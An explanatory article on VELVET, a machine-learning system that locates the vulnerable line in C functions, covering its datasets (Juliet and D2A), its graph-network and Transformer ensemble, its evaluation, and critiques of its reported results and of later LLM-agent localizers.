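# VELVET: locating the vulnerable statement in source code, and how far its data can be trusted

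## The task and the two datasets

VELVET is a machine-learning system for finding security flaws in C programs. It takes a single function, a block of code that does one job within a larger program, and outputs the line where a flaw most probably takes effect. Yangruibo Ding, Gail Kaiser and Baishakhi Ray of Columbia University built it with Sahil Suneja, Yunhui Zheng, Jim Laredo and Alessandro Morari of IBM Research. They released the paper in December 2021 and published it in 2022 at SANER, an IEEE conference on software analysis.

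Most learned systems before VELVET did vulnerability detection, which means deciding whether a piece of code, usually one function, contains a security flaw. VELVET's main task is statement-level localization, or finding the line within a function where the flaw lies. A developer who is told only that a function is flawed must still search it for that line. In the real-world data that Ding, Suneja and colleagues describe in *VELVET* (2021), functions average 80.3 lines and the longest has 1,269.

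Older tools have weaknesses too. A static analyzer looks for flaws in code without running it. It can identify a specific line, but it depends on known patterns and tends to raise many false alarms. Dynamic analysis runs the program and looks for failures, so it misses flaws in code that the run never reaches.

### Trigger line and line to fix

Ding and colleagues illustrate the task with a flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source library for audio and video. According to the flaw's entry in MITRE's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, *CVE-2013-7009*, the function `rpza_decode_stream` does not properly track a pointer to pixel data. A specially made video file in Apple's RPZA format can therefore make the program access memory outside an array, which lets an attacker crash the program and possibly do worse.

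The function fills in a picture in blocks of four by four pixels. Counting from the function's first line, line 16 sets `pixel_ptr`, part of the current block's position, to 0. Line 138 adds `pixel_ptr` to `row_ptr` to get `block_ptr`, and line 146 stores a colour at `pixels[block_ptr]`. If `block_ptr` lies outside the array, line 146 overwrites memory the program should not touch. Line 146 doesn't look wrong on its own, so to see the flaw, a reader has to know what line 138 computed and what values its variables started with, about 130 lines earlier.

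In the VELVET paper's listing, a comment at line 16 gives the fix as changing an initial value from 0 to −4. The actual patch, Niedermayer's *avcodec/rpza* (2013), fixes the bug by moving a check ahead of the write. The old code drew each block and then called `ADVANCE_BLOCK`, which moves the position forward and checks it. Niedermayer moved this call ahead of the drawing in three branches of the function. Because the position now advances once before the first block is drawn, it has to start at −4 to reach 0. The new value alone would not fix the bug, and would put the first block four positions before the start of the array.

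"The vulnerable line" can therefore mean line 146, where the damage happens, or line 16 and the three moved calls, where a programmer has to edit. VELVET's labels mark line 146, the trigger line, though not all tools follow this convention. RATS, one of the static analyzers Ding and colleagues compared with VELVET, tends to report the root cause, such as line 16, so they excluded it from the localization comparison. Even when VELVET's answer is correct, a developer still has to trace the damage back to its cause.

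Even the trigger line is not unique in this function. The original bug report, *ffplay* by ami_stuff, includes the output of Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program's use of memory. Valgrind found invalid writes at lines 147 and 196, counted this time from the top of the file. Going by the line numbers in Niedermayer's patch, those writes are in two of the three branches that the patch repaired, and the line that VELVET marks is in the third. Yet every vulnerable function in VELVET's data has exactly one marked line. Ding and colleagues attributed this restriction to the annotated data they had and planned to lift it later. Until then, a model that picked either of the other two writes would be counted as wrong, even though it had found a real trigger of the same flaw.

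### Juliet: planted flaws

Line-level labels for real code take a lot of work to produce, because somebody has to find the vulnerable statement in each function. Ding and colleagues therefore combined a large artificial dataset with a small real one.

The artificial dataset is the Juliet Test Suite. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it to measure static analyzers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes it. The version that VELVET uses has 64,099 test cases in its C and C++ part (Black, 2018, *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*). Each case is a small program built around one deliberately planted flaw. According to the user guide, NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), agency staff wrote source files containing the flaws, and a template program turned most of them into families of variants. The baseline variant has the flaw in its simplest form. Others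 put extra control flow around it, such as a condition that is always true, or pass the dangerous data through several functions and files.

In a typical case from *juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the flawed function sets up two buffers, one with room for 50 integers and one for 100. It points the variable `data` at the smaller buffer and then copies 100 integers into it, so the last 50 are written past its end. A comment beginning "FLAW" is above the line that picks the smaller buffer, and one beginning "POTENTIAL FLAW" is above the copy. The safe version of the function picks the larger buffer.

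One comment marks the cause and the other marks the trigger, which is the same ambiguity as in the FFmpeg example. Under VELVET's rule, the labelled line is the copy. The NSA lists this ambiguity among the reasons that tools are hard to compare on ordinary code, since some tools report the source of bad data and others report the "sink" where the program misuses it.

NIST publishes a machine-readable file with the kinds and locations of the weaknesses, which Black (2025) describes in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, so nobody has to label the cases by hand. Flawed functions also have "bad" in their names, and their sound counterparts have "good". These names are useful for scoring a static analyzer, but a model that learns from the text of the code could use them to tell whether a function has a flaw, though not on which line. Ding and colleagues do not describe removing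 the names.

The suite is convenient but less realistic than ordinary code. Black calls the code in such suites "far from what is usually written and used". The NSA warned in 2012 that the simplicity of the test cases may inflate results, because a tool may report flaws in them that it would rarely report in ordinary code. The frequencies of flaws are also artificial, because the suite covers each type whether it is common or rare in practice.

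### D2A: warnings that disappear after a fix

The real code comes from D2A, an IBM dataset (Zheng, Pujar and colleagues, 2021). Zheng, Laredo and Morari worked on both D2A and VELVET. D2A starts from the warnings of the static analyzer Infer, which give the type and line of each suspected flaw and the chain of steps leading up to it. These warnings contain nearly everything a line-level dataset needs, but most of them are false. Eight developers reviewed 166 security-related warnings that Infer had raised on one version of the encryption library OpenSSL and confirmed 13.

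Zheng and colleagues used the history of each project to pick out the better warnings. Programmers save their changes in commits, each with a short message. A program trained on the wording of published vulnerability reports selected 14,447 commits whose messages suggested a security fix, from six projects: OpenSSL, FFmpeg, libav, NGINX, libtiff and the Apache web server httpd. The researchers then ran Infer on the code just before and just after each selected commit, and completed both runs for 11,846. Infer can produce different results on the same code when it runs in parallel, so they ran it in a single thread, and one before-and-after pair of FFmpeg took 12 hours.

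Comparing the two runs sorts the warnings into three groups. Some appear both before and after the commit, some only after it, and some only before it. Those that appear only before are the candidates, since the commit may have removed a real flaw. Zheng and colleagues merged duplicates across versions, ignoring file names and line numbers because the same code often moves, and then applied two filters:

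- If a warning disappears and comes back in a later version, they count it as a false alarm. Infer probably just missed it once.
- If the commit changed none of the code along the warning's chain of steps, they count it as a false alarm too, because the commit can hardly have fixed it.

The warnings that survived became positive examples, and all the others became negative ones. Out of some 349 million reports, this left 18,653 positives and about 1.28 million negatives. The repaired version of the code for each positive serves as a further negative example, and these matched pairs form a balanced set.

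In one labelled record, Infer reports a possible buffer overrun at line 178 of httpd's `mod_proxy_fcgi.c`, because it could not find an upper limit for the index into an array of size 10. The recorded change in the commit starts at line 177, so the trigger line and the line to fix are adjacent. In the FFmpeg example, they are 130 lines apart.

The labels rest on sensible but indirect reasoning. A warning can vanish because a programmer fixed the flaw, or because an unrelated edit to the same code changed Infer's analysis, so Zheng and colleagues describe their positives as "very likely" to be real bugs. A flaw that Infer cannot detect also never becomes a positive example, however clearly the commit message describes it.

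### What VELVET took from each

Ding and colleagues extracted around 24,000 vulnerable and 26,000 non-vulnerable functions from Juliet, covering 118 classes of weakness. From D2A they derived about 2,500 of each. The real-world D2A sample is about a tenth the size of the artificial Juliet sample and has a much narrower mix of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Share in Juliet | Share in D2A |
|---|---|---|
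| Integer overflow | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Buffer overrun | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| Null pointer dereference (two categories) | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Uninitialized value | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Dead store | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Memory leak | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Use after free | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Divide by zero | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The Juliet column adds up to only 56% because the rest of that dataset consists of flaws with no counterpart in the D2A sample. In D2A, integer overflows (a calculation whose result is too large or too small for its variable) and buffer overruns together make up 87%. This share reflects Infer's settings as well as the C programs themselves. Zheng and colleagues had switched on every Infer check for those two types, although Infer leaves some of its checks off by default as not yet ready for production use. Some entries are also not strictly security flaws. One example is a dead store, which is a value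 that the program saves and never reads. Zheng and colleagues left dead stores out of their review of OpenSSL because they have no direct bearing on security.

### How to score the two tasks

About half of the functions are vulnerable, but few of their lines are. In an 80-line function with one line marked vulnerable, a random guess at that line is right about once in 80 tries. Detection and localization therefore need separate measures, and a small invented example shows how they work.

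Suppose a model examines ten functions, four of which are vulnerable. It flags five, and three of those are vulnerable. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging every function.

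None of these three numbers depends on which line the model picks. Ding and colleagues count a detection as correct when the model flags a vulnerable function, even if it picks the wrong line. Top-1 accuracy measures localization. It is the share of vulnerable functions for which the model's first choice of line is the labelled one. If the first choice is correct in two of the four vulnerable functions, top-1 accuracy is 50%. Top-3 accuracy counts a success if the labelled line is among the model's three highest-ranked choices.

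Ding and colleagues also report the prediction distance, the number of lines between the model's choice and the labeled line, reasoning that a near miss still helps a developer who looks at the surrounding code. In the FFmpeg function, choosing line 138 would give a distance of 8, while choosing line 16, which the programmer did have to change, would give a distance of 130.

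## How VELVET chooses a line

To locate the vulnerable line in a function, VELVET converts the function into a graph whose nodes are pieces of code, scores every node, and outputs the line containing the top-scoring node. Two neural networks score the nodes separately, and VELVET averages their scores.

### From source code to numbers

The graph is a code property graph. *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) introduced this format for finding flaws in C code. A code property graph combines three older representations of a program. The abstract syntax tree shows how the parts of each statement nest. The control flow graph shows the order in which statements can run. The program dependence graph links a statement that sets a variable with the statements that may use that value, and a condition with the statements that run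 only if it holds.

Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with a function of four statements: `int x = source()`, `if (x < MAX)`, `int y = 2 * x` and `sink(y)`. The syntax tree splits the third statement into `y` and the product of 2 and `x` that is assigned to it. Control flow edges lead from the condition into the block or straight to the function's exit. Data edges run from the first statement to the two that use `x`, and from the third to `sink(y)`. All three representations have a node for each statement and condition, so the combined graph can keep the syntax tree's nodes and add the control flow and data edges to them.

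The inventors of the format wrote search patterns for it by hand and found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. VELVET instead learns its patterns from labelled functions. Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, builds the graphs, which Ding and colleagues report takes 26.8 seconds per thousand functions. In one group of their test functions, the average function had about 28 lines and its graph had 138 nodes, or about five nodes per line.

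Neural networks need numbers as input, so the next step turns each node into a vector, which is a list of numbers. word2vec gives each word a vector, with similar vectors for words used in similar surroundings. Ding and colleagues trained it on the code tokens in their data (keywords, variable names, operators and so on), then joined the vectors of a node's tokens end to end to form the node's vector. This vector describes only the node's own text. The two networks then add information about the rest of the function, each in a different way.

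### The graph network

The first network is a gated graph neural network, or GGNN, a design from Li, Zemel and colleagues (2015), in *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks*. It updates every node from its neighbours in rounds, a procedure called message passing. Write h_v for the current vector of node v. In each round the network computes

m_v = Σ A_type · h_u + b

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The matrix A_type depends on the type and direction of the edge, so the network can learn to treat a data edge differently from a syntax edge. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then mixes this message with what the node already held:

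new h_v = (1 − z) ⊙ h_v + z ⊙ c

Here c is a candidate vector computed from the message and the old vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of z are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old entry to replace. The network learns how to compute c and z.

VELVET runs eight rounds, and information moves one edge per round, so a node's final vector can reflect only nodes within eight edges of it. This is why Ding and colleagues call the GGNN their local model. More rounds would extend its reach, but Hellendoorn, Maniatis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Global Relational Models of Source Code* that training time grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

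"Local" refers to distance in the graph, which can be much shorter than distance on the page. In the FFmpeg function, data can flow from line 16 to line 138 and from there to the faulty write at line 146. If Joern draws both data edges, lines 16 and 146 are two steps apart, well within the GGNN's range. Ding and colleagues use this function to argue that the system also needs a global model, but it's a weaker example than the 130-line gap makes it seem. A better example would be a function where the two statements are connected only through a long series of intermediate statements.

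### The Transformer

The second network is a Transformer, in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other element directly. VELVET's version has six layers, each with eight attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, every node i gets a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector. The head computes

e_ij = q_i · k_j / √N

for every pair of nodes, where N is the length of the vectors. It then turns the numbers for node i into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of all the nodes' values. Two nodes at opposite ends of a function are therefore one step apart. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, gives these short paths as a reason that it learns long-range connections more easily.

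Long functions require a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Assuming five nodes per line, the longest function in the D2A sample would have more than 6,000 nodes, and each head would compute about 40 million values of e_ij.

Ding and colleagues give the Transformer only the nodes of the syntax tree, in source-code order, without the edges. It has to learn from examples which statements depend on which. They left out the edges because they wanted it to pick up connections that are not explicit in the graph. They also train it from scratch, unlike models such as CodeBERT, which are pre-trained on large amounts of code. In November 2023 they announced a new implementation that would use such models.

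### From scores to a line

Both networks end in the same way. A final layer reduces each node's vector to a single score, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

s_i = w · h_i + b_i

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

loss = −log p_y

If the network gives the correct node, y, a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 5% the loss is 3.0. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising y's probability lowers the total probability of the other nodes.

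In training, the only node that counts as correct for each function is the syntax-tree node for the labelled statement. Testing is more lenient, because Ding and colleagues map the chosen node back to its line and compare line numbers. A model that picks the variable `colorA` inside line 146, rather than the whole assignment, still gets credit. Top-3 accuracy also uses the three top-ranked nodes, not lines, so the three choices may cover only one or two lines.

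A function without a flaw has no vulnerable node to select, so Ding and colleagues add a dummy node, with index 0, to every graph and treat it as the correct answer for such functions. One classifier can then both detect and locate vulnerabilities. If the dummy node gets the top score, VELVET labels the function not vulnerable. Otherwise, it labels the function vulnerable and selects a line. The idea has precedents. Li and colleagues describe an earlier "super node" for classifying whole graphs, connected to every other node by a special type of edge, and Hellendoorn and colleagues give their models a "no-bug location" to point to. Ding and colleagues do not specify how their dummy node is connected, though in a GGNN a node without edges would receive no messages.

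This arrangement can produce a "not vulnerable" result even when a flaw is more likely than not, because the dummy node's probability is compared with each line's separately rather than with their total. Suppose a network gives the dummy node 40% and three suspicious lines 20% each. The total probability of a flaw is 60%, but the top choice is still "not vulnerable".

Ding and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on vulnerable functions only, for the tests in which every function is known to be vulnerable. The dummy node is never the correct answer in these tests.

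### Averaging the two networks

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models. VELVET's rule is

S = 0.5 · S(GGNN) + 0.5 · S(Transformer)

and the node with the highest S wins. The table applies it to three nodes, with invented scores on which the two networks disagree. The probabilities in brackets are what softmax would make of each network's scores.

| Node | GGNN | Transformer | Average score | Average probability |
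|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy node | 0 (4.5%) | 4 (26.8%) | 2.0 | 15.7% |
| Line 138 | 3 (90.9%) | −1 (0.2%) | 1.0 | 45.6% |
| Line 146 | 0 (4.5%) | 5 (73.0%) | 2.5 | 38.8% |

The GGNN ranks line 138 highest and the Transformer line 146. VELVET would choose line 146, even though the GGNN gives line 138 a higher probability than the Transformer gives line 146. Averaging the probabilities would have selected line 138.

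The results differ because VELVET averages the raw scores, so the network whose scores spread more widely has more influence. The Transformer's scores span six points here and the GGNN's only three. Tripling all the GGNN's scores would not change how it ranks the nodes, but line 138 would then win with an average of 4. The training doesn't force the two networks' scores onto the same scale. *Federated Skewed Label Learning with Logits Fusion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect, in which the most confident model dominates when the raw scores of different kinds of model are added up.

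Averaging raw scores picks the same node as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, as *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows, because a raw score equals the logarithm of the node's probability plus a constant that is the same for every node in that network. A geometric mean is low when any factor is close to zero. In the example, the Transformer's 0.2% puts line 138 last, although the GGNN gives it 90.9%.

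That can be an advantage, and work outside software security supports VELVET's choice. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, combined networks trained on different kinds of input, such as sound and video, and found it "crucial" to average raw scores rather than probabilities. One reason, according to *HEDGE* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-generated images, is that softmax turns large differences in score into probabilities near 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly the models disagree. Ding and colleagues do not report trying both methods on code, so it is unclear which suits VELVET better. They mention that the models could be weighted unequally, but this would need a further rule for setting the weights. To soften disagreements, they instead tried an ensemble of four, adding a second GGNN and a second Transformer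 that started from different random weights.

### Training

The two networks train independently. Each trains first on Juliet for ten epochs (passes through the training functions) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, then on D2A for 50 epochs at 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how much each step changes the network's weights, and the lower rate lets the network adjust to real code without overwriting what it learned from artificial code. Ding and colleagues hoped that simple planted flaws would teach the basic patterns, since 2,500 real examples are too few to train on alone. They chose the number of epochs by training until the loss on a separate validation set had not fallen for three epochs in a row. Training took 14 hours on Juliet and 24 on D2A, on a single consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

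Both datasets are split 90:5:5 into training, validation and test functions. Ding and colleagues sorted the D2A functions by commit date before splitting them, so the model trains on older code and is tested on the newest 5%. This is close to how a developer would use such a tool. With a random split, a model could train on a fix made in 2019 and then be tested on code from 2015. Sorting by date does not separate the projects, however, so the test set can still contain code similar to training code from the same project. The test set is also small, with about 250 functions, half of them vulnerable.

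For Juliet, the paper gives only the split ratio. Most Juliet cases belong to families of variants built from the same flaw, and the paper does not mention keeping each family on one side of the split. If variants ended up on both sides, the test would partly measure whether the model recognizes a flaw from training when the control flow around it changes.

### Three rival designs

VELVET combines local and global information only at the last step. Ding and colleagues compared it with three designs that combine them inside a single network. They put each design into the same framework and changed nothing else.

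Two of them come from Hellendoorn and colleagues, who built them to find places in Python functions where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Graph-Sandwich alternates the two kinds of layer. Some rounds of message passing along the edges follow a layer that covers the whole sequence, and another such layer follows them. In the version tested against VELVET, the sequence layers are Transformer layers. GREAT keeps the Transformer and adds the graph to its attention formula:

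e_ij = (q_i + b_ij) · k_j / √N

The extra term b_ij depends on the type of edge between nodes i and j, if there is one. Attention still covers every pair of nodes, but the network can learn to give more weight to certain nodes, for example a statement that supplies a variable's value.

The third design is the part of Hoppity (Dinella, Dai and colleagues, 2020) that locates bugs in JavaScript programs before repairing them. A graph network produces a vector for every node, and a "controller" vector summarizes the whole program and any edits made so far. Hoppity picks the node whose vector has the largest inner product with the controller, so global information affects the choice only through the controller.

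Ding and colleagues argue that layers stacked in one network share what they learn, whereas networks trained separately learn more varied patterns. This is a reasonable case for an ensemble, but it does not quite match their own view that a reader needs nearby and distant context together. In Graph-Sandwich, information from the far end of a function can reach a node through a Transformer layer and then travel along a data edge. VELVET's GGNN cannot use anything the Transformer has found, because VELVET combines only the two networks' final scores.

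### What the design leaves out

VELVET selects one line per function, and softmax makes the probabilities of all the nodes sum to one. If a function had several triggers, as in the FFmpeg example, they would have to share that probability. Selecting several lines would require labels that mark more than one line, and either a different loss or a cut-off score in place of the single top choice.

VELVET's graph is also limited to a single function. If a function copies `n` bytes into a buffer and `n` is one of its parameters, whether the copy is safe may depend on a check in the calling code, which the graph does not include. Some Juliet variants deliberately pass dangerous data through several functions, and D2A's warnings come with a record of the calls that lead to the flaw. VELVET takes the labelled line from that record but not the calls, so for some flaws its input lacks the evidence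 needed to tell whether the code is vulnerable.

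## Results on synthetic and real code

Ding and colleagues ran two main tests. In the first, which resembles ordinary use of a static analyzer, VELVET is given a mix of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions and has to detect the vulnerable ones and pick the vulnerable line in each. In the second, every function is vulnerable and VELVET only has to pick the line. The table gives its top-1 accuracy in each test.

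| Test | Juliet | D2A |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and sound functions mixed | 99.6% | 30.1% |
| Vulnerable functions only | 99.6% | 43.6% |

For a developer with unreviewed code, 30.1% is the relevant figure, because the 43.6% applies only when something else has already found the vulnerable functions without making mistakes.

### Detecting and locating together

Ding and colleagues published only percentages for this test, but the counts can be calculated. The D2A test set has 133 vulnerable functions. Recall of 48.1% means VELVET flagged 64 of them, and precision of 76.2% means it flagged 84 functions in all. The other percentages for VELVET and its rival designs are consistent with a total of 98 non-vulnerable functions, with one exception discussed below.

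| VELVET's output | Vulnerable functions (133) | Sound functions (98) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled line | 40 | – |
| Flagged, any other line | 24 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 69 | 78 |

Slightly under half of the 84 alarms pointed to the labelled line, and VELVET missed more than half of the vulnerable functions. In the 64 vulnerable functions it flagged, it picked the labelled line 62.5% of the time. That is well above the 43.6% in the second test, probably because the flaws it detects are also easier to locate.

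F1 is a misleading measure here. A program that called every function vulnerable would have a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 100%, giving it an F1 of 73.1%, higher than VELVET's 59.0%. VELVET's advantage over such a program is fewer false alarms, with a precision of 76.2%.

The exception is VELVET's detection accuracy, the share of all functions it correctly classifies as vulnerable or not. Ding and colleagues give 58.9%, but the counts imply 142 correct out of 231, or 61.5%. The same calculation reproduces their figures for the GGNN alone (56.7%) and the Transformer alone (59.3%), so the 58.9% is probably a mistake. They remark that the Transformer detects slightly better than the VELVET ensemble, and suggest that the GGNN dilutes the Transformer's global view. At 61.5%, the ensemble does better than the Transformer, so no such explanation is needed. It still classifies only nine more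 functions correctly than a rule that calls every function vulnerable.

### The comparison with static analyzers

The claim that VELVET performs 4.5 times better than static analyzers on real code is based on one tool, FlawFinder, which scored 6.7% against VELVET's 30.1%. On Juliet, the best analyzer, Infer, located 36.9%, and VELVET did 2.7 times better.

Ding and colleagues left Infer out of the D2A comparison because D2A's labels come from Infer's warnings. RATS, which tends to report causes rather than trigger lines, has no localization score. That leaves FlawFinder for comparing localization, and it flagged only 6.0% of the vulnerable functions in D2A. VELVET had also trained on earlier code from the same projects, while FlawFinder applies general rules.

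FlawFinder's localization figure of 6.7% is doubtful because it is higher than the tool's recall of 6.0%, and a tool can't pick the right line in more functions than it flags. The GGNN's results on Juliet have the same problem, with the right line located in 98.5% of vulnerable functions but only 89.0% of them detected. Some of the localization figures may cover only the functions that a tool flagged. If FlawFinder located the right line in no more than 6.0% of vulnerable functions, VELVET would do so at least five times as often, but FlawFinder finds very little in this dataset.

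### Current systems on the same problem

False alarms remain a problem for much newer systems. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that are built on large language models and can search a project's whole repository for context. One agent proposes suspicious statements, and a second tries to confirm or rule out each one. The test used 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions from PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset with stricter labels than earlier datasets.

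Depending on the language model, the first agent named at least one correct statement in 56–77% of the vulnerable functions, proposing four to six candidates per function on average. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at its highest tested effort, the second agent confirmed a correct statement, with an acceptable explanation, in 73% of the vulnerable functions. It also confirmed a flaw in 54% of the patched functions, a share that ranged from 23% to 61% across all the models.

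These percentages are not directly comparable with VELVET's because the code is different and the agents may name several statements, while VELVET can name only one. Pinzger and colleagues do use a similar target, the statement that performs the unsafe operation rather than the lines changed by the fix. They found more than one such statement in 82 of the 200 functions, so VELVET's restriction to a single labelled line would be a poor fit for a large share of real flaws.

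### Locating a flaw in a function known to be vulnerable

In the second test, VELVET ranked the labelled line first in 58 of the 133 D2A functions and in the top three in 85 (63.9%). Its top-ranked line was on average 7.0 lines from the labelled one.

The average distance of 7.0 lines includes 58 correct choices, each counted as zero, so the 75 wrong choices must have been about 12 lines off on average. That still narrows the search in a function of 80 lines. Ding and colleagues describe the result as locating flaws within a seven-line window, but a developer looking seven lines either side of VELVET's choice would often miss the flaw.

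The results also suggest that someone with a fairly good detector should pair it with a localizer trained only on vulnerable functions. For the pair to locate as many flaws as VELVET did in the mixed test, the detector would have to find about 69% of the vulnerable functions, assuming that flaws in those functions were no easier to locate than flaws in the rest. VELVET's own recall was 48.1%.

With only 133 functions, the 95% confidence interval around 43.6% is about 35% to 52% by the usual formula. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. VELVET's accuracy was 39.9%, with an average distance of 8.6 lines. The cross-validation tested far more functions, but it lacks the safeguard of the date-ordered split.

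VELVET was also trained on the other D2A projects and tested on httpd, the Apache web server. It located the vulnerable statement on the first guess in 41.8% of cases and within five guesses in 60.0%, so it does not seem to depend heavily on having seen earlier code from the same project. However, the httpd labels come from the same process as the training labels, so this tests VELVET on a new project but not on an independent dataset.

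### How much the ensemble adds

The abstract of the VELVET paper reports that the system outperforms other neural networks by 5.3–29.0%. These are relative improvements of VELVET's 43.6% over Graph-Sandwich's 41.4% and over the 33.8% of the GGNN alone. The gaps are 2.2 and 9.8 percentage points. The counts in the table are again calculated from the percentages.

| Model | D2A lines located, of 133 | Accuracy | Ten-fold accuracy |
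|---|---|---|---|
| VELVET with four networks | 61 | 45.9% | not reported |
| VELVET | 58 | 43.6% | 39.9% |
| Graph-Sandwich | 55 | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| Transformer alone | 53 | 39.8% | 37.9% |
| GREAT | 49 | 36.8% | 37.9% |
| Hoppity | 47 | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| GGNN alone | 45 | 33.8% | 34.4% |

The best evidence for combining the two networks is that they succeed on partly different functions. Both located the same 37 flaws, the Transformer located 16 that the GGNN missed, and the GGNN located 8 that the Transformer missed. Choosing the right network for every function would have located 61. Averaging the two located 58, more than either network alone.

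Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the Transformer's global view and the GGNN's local one. The functions that only the Transformer got right averaged 48 lines, against 28 for those that only the GGNN got right. In their first example, OpenSSL's `ecdh_KDF_X9_63`, only the Transformer located the `memcpy` at line 42, which copies `outlen` bytes from the buffer `mtmp`, declared at line 19. Only the GGNN succeeded on their second, FFmpeg's `read_audio_mux_element`, where line 15 reads a length and line 19 multiplies it by 8 and adds 256, which can overflow.

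The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The averages come from 16 and 8 functions, and the OpenSSL example has the same weakness as the FFmpeg one because a data edge could lead straight from the last listed change to `outlen`, at line 35, to the `memcpy`. The GGNN may do worse on long functions simply because it has more nodes to choose from. A better test would compare the two networks by how many edges separate the trigger from the statements it depends on.

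The case for an ensemble over a single combined network is weaker still. VELVET leads Graph-Sandwich by three functions. In the cross-validation, the lead shrinks to 0.6 percentage points, although Ding and colleagues say VELVET wins there "by a clear margin". VELVET's average distance is better, at 8.6 lines against 9.5, but GREAT almost matches it with 8.7.

The four-network version, with two of each kind, located three more flaws than VELVET and raised top-3 accuracy from 63.9% to 68.4%. In the mixed test it located 42 lines instead of 40. Averaging more models seems to help a little, even when they share a design. Ding and colleagues do not report an ensemble of two Transformers to compare with VELVET, so we can't tell how much of VELVET's gain comes from combining local and global context and how much from averaging any two models.

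### What fine-tuning shows

Ding and colleagues tested the model on D2A before and after the second stage of training, which also uses D2A, to measure what that stage adds to the first.

| Result on D2A | After Juliet only | After Juliet and D2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines located, vulnerable functions only | 12.0% | 43.6% |
| Average distance | 14.8 lines | 7.0 lines |
| Lines located, mixed functions | 3.8% | 30.1% |

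The VELVET paper takes the 12.0% as a sign that the Juliet model already understands a significant portion of real-world patterns. Some of what the model learned probably does carry over, but on the mixed test it located only 5 of the 133 flaws. The percentages imply that it flagged 97 of the 133 vulnerable functions (73%) and 65 of the 98 sound ones (66%). It could barely tell the two apart in real code, although it was almost perfect on Juliet.

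Real training data clearly helps. This experiment does not show whether the synthetic data also helps, because Ding and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on D2A alone. Pre-training on Juliet may account for a large part of the 43.6% or for none of it.

### Why near-perfect Juliet scores are weak evidence

Every neural network in the comparison located at least 98% of the Juliet flaws when trained only on vulnerable functions. Scores this close together can hardly show which design is better. There is also direct evidence that models can score well on Juliet for the wrong reasons.

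Four of VELVET's IBM authors had investigated this with a colleague, Yufan Zhuang. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, started with functions that a model had correctly classified as vulnerable and shrank them step by step. Their program removes a chunk of code, at first as much as half of the function and later as little as a single token. It keeps the shorter version if three conditions hold:

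- The code still compiles.
- The removal has not introduced a new flaw.
- The model still classifies the code as vulnerable.

The process stops when removing any single remaining token would break a condition. If the original flaw is still there, the researchers count the model as having relied on it. If the flaw is gone but the model's prediction hasn't changed, the model must have been responding to something else.

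In one Juliet function, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The shrunken version kept the buffer and an empty loop but lost the copy statement. A model with an F1 of 97% still classified this version as vulnerable.

Suneja and colleagues measured signal-aware recall, the share of all vulnerable functions that the model detects and that still contain their flaw after shrinking. They tested three kinds of neural network, including a graph network with a GGNN layer similar to the one in VELVET. On Juliet, the graph network's ordinary recall was 99.9% and its signal-aware recall was 76.8%. On functions derived from D2A, the figures were 69.8% and 60.8%. The model missed far more flaws in real code, but a smaller share of its detections there depended on irrelevant features.

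Both signal-aware figures are upper limits. The shrinking stops at the first version from which no single token can be removed without changing the model's verdict, but an even shorter version without the flaw might have kept that verdict. About 14% of the detected Juliet functions could not be shrunk, mostly because they needed Windows files that the researchers' Linux machines lacked. The check for the flaw was also lenient, because where Infer's verdict did not match the original flaw, the researchers compared lines of code and accepted partial matches.

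A follow-up, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021), used a stricter check that relied on Infer alone. It gives the example of a faulty `memcpy` call that loses the word `memcpy` during shrinking. The copy no longer happens, but the older check would still have counted the leftover line as the flaw. A graph network with recall of 99.9% on Juliet had signal-aware recall of only 12.8% under the stricter check, compared with 48.4% under the older one. The stricter check doesn't explain the whole drop from the earlier study's 76.8%, because the two studies used different selections of Juliet functions.

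The same team then added the shortened functions to the training data, labelling each by whether it still contained its flaw. Signal-aware recall on Juliet rose from 12.8% to 61.8%, while F1 stayed at 99.9%. F1 therefore could not be used to tell a model that mostly ignored the flaws from one that relied on them much more often.

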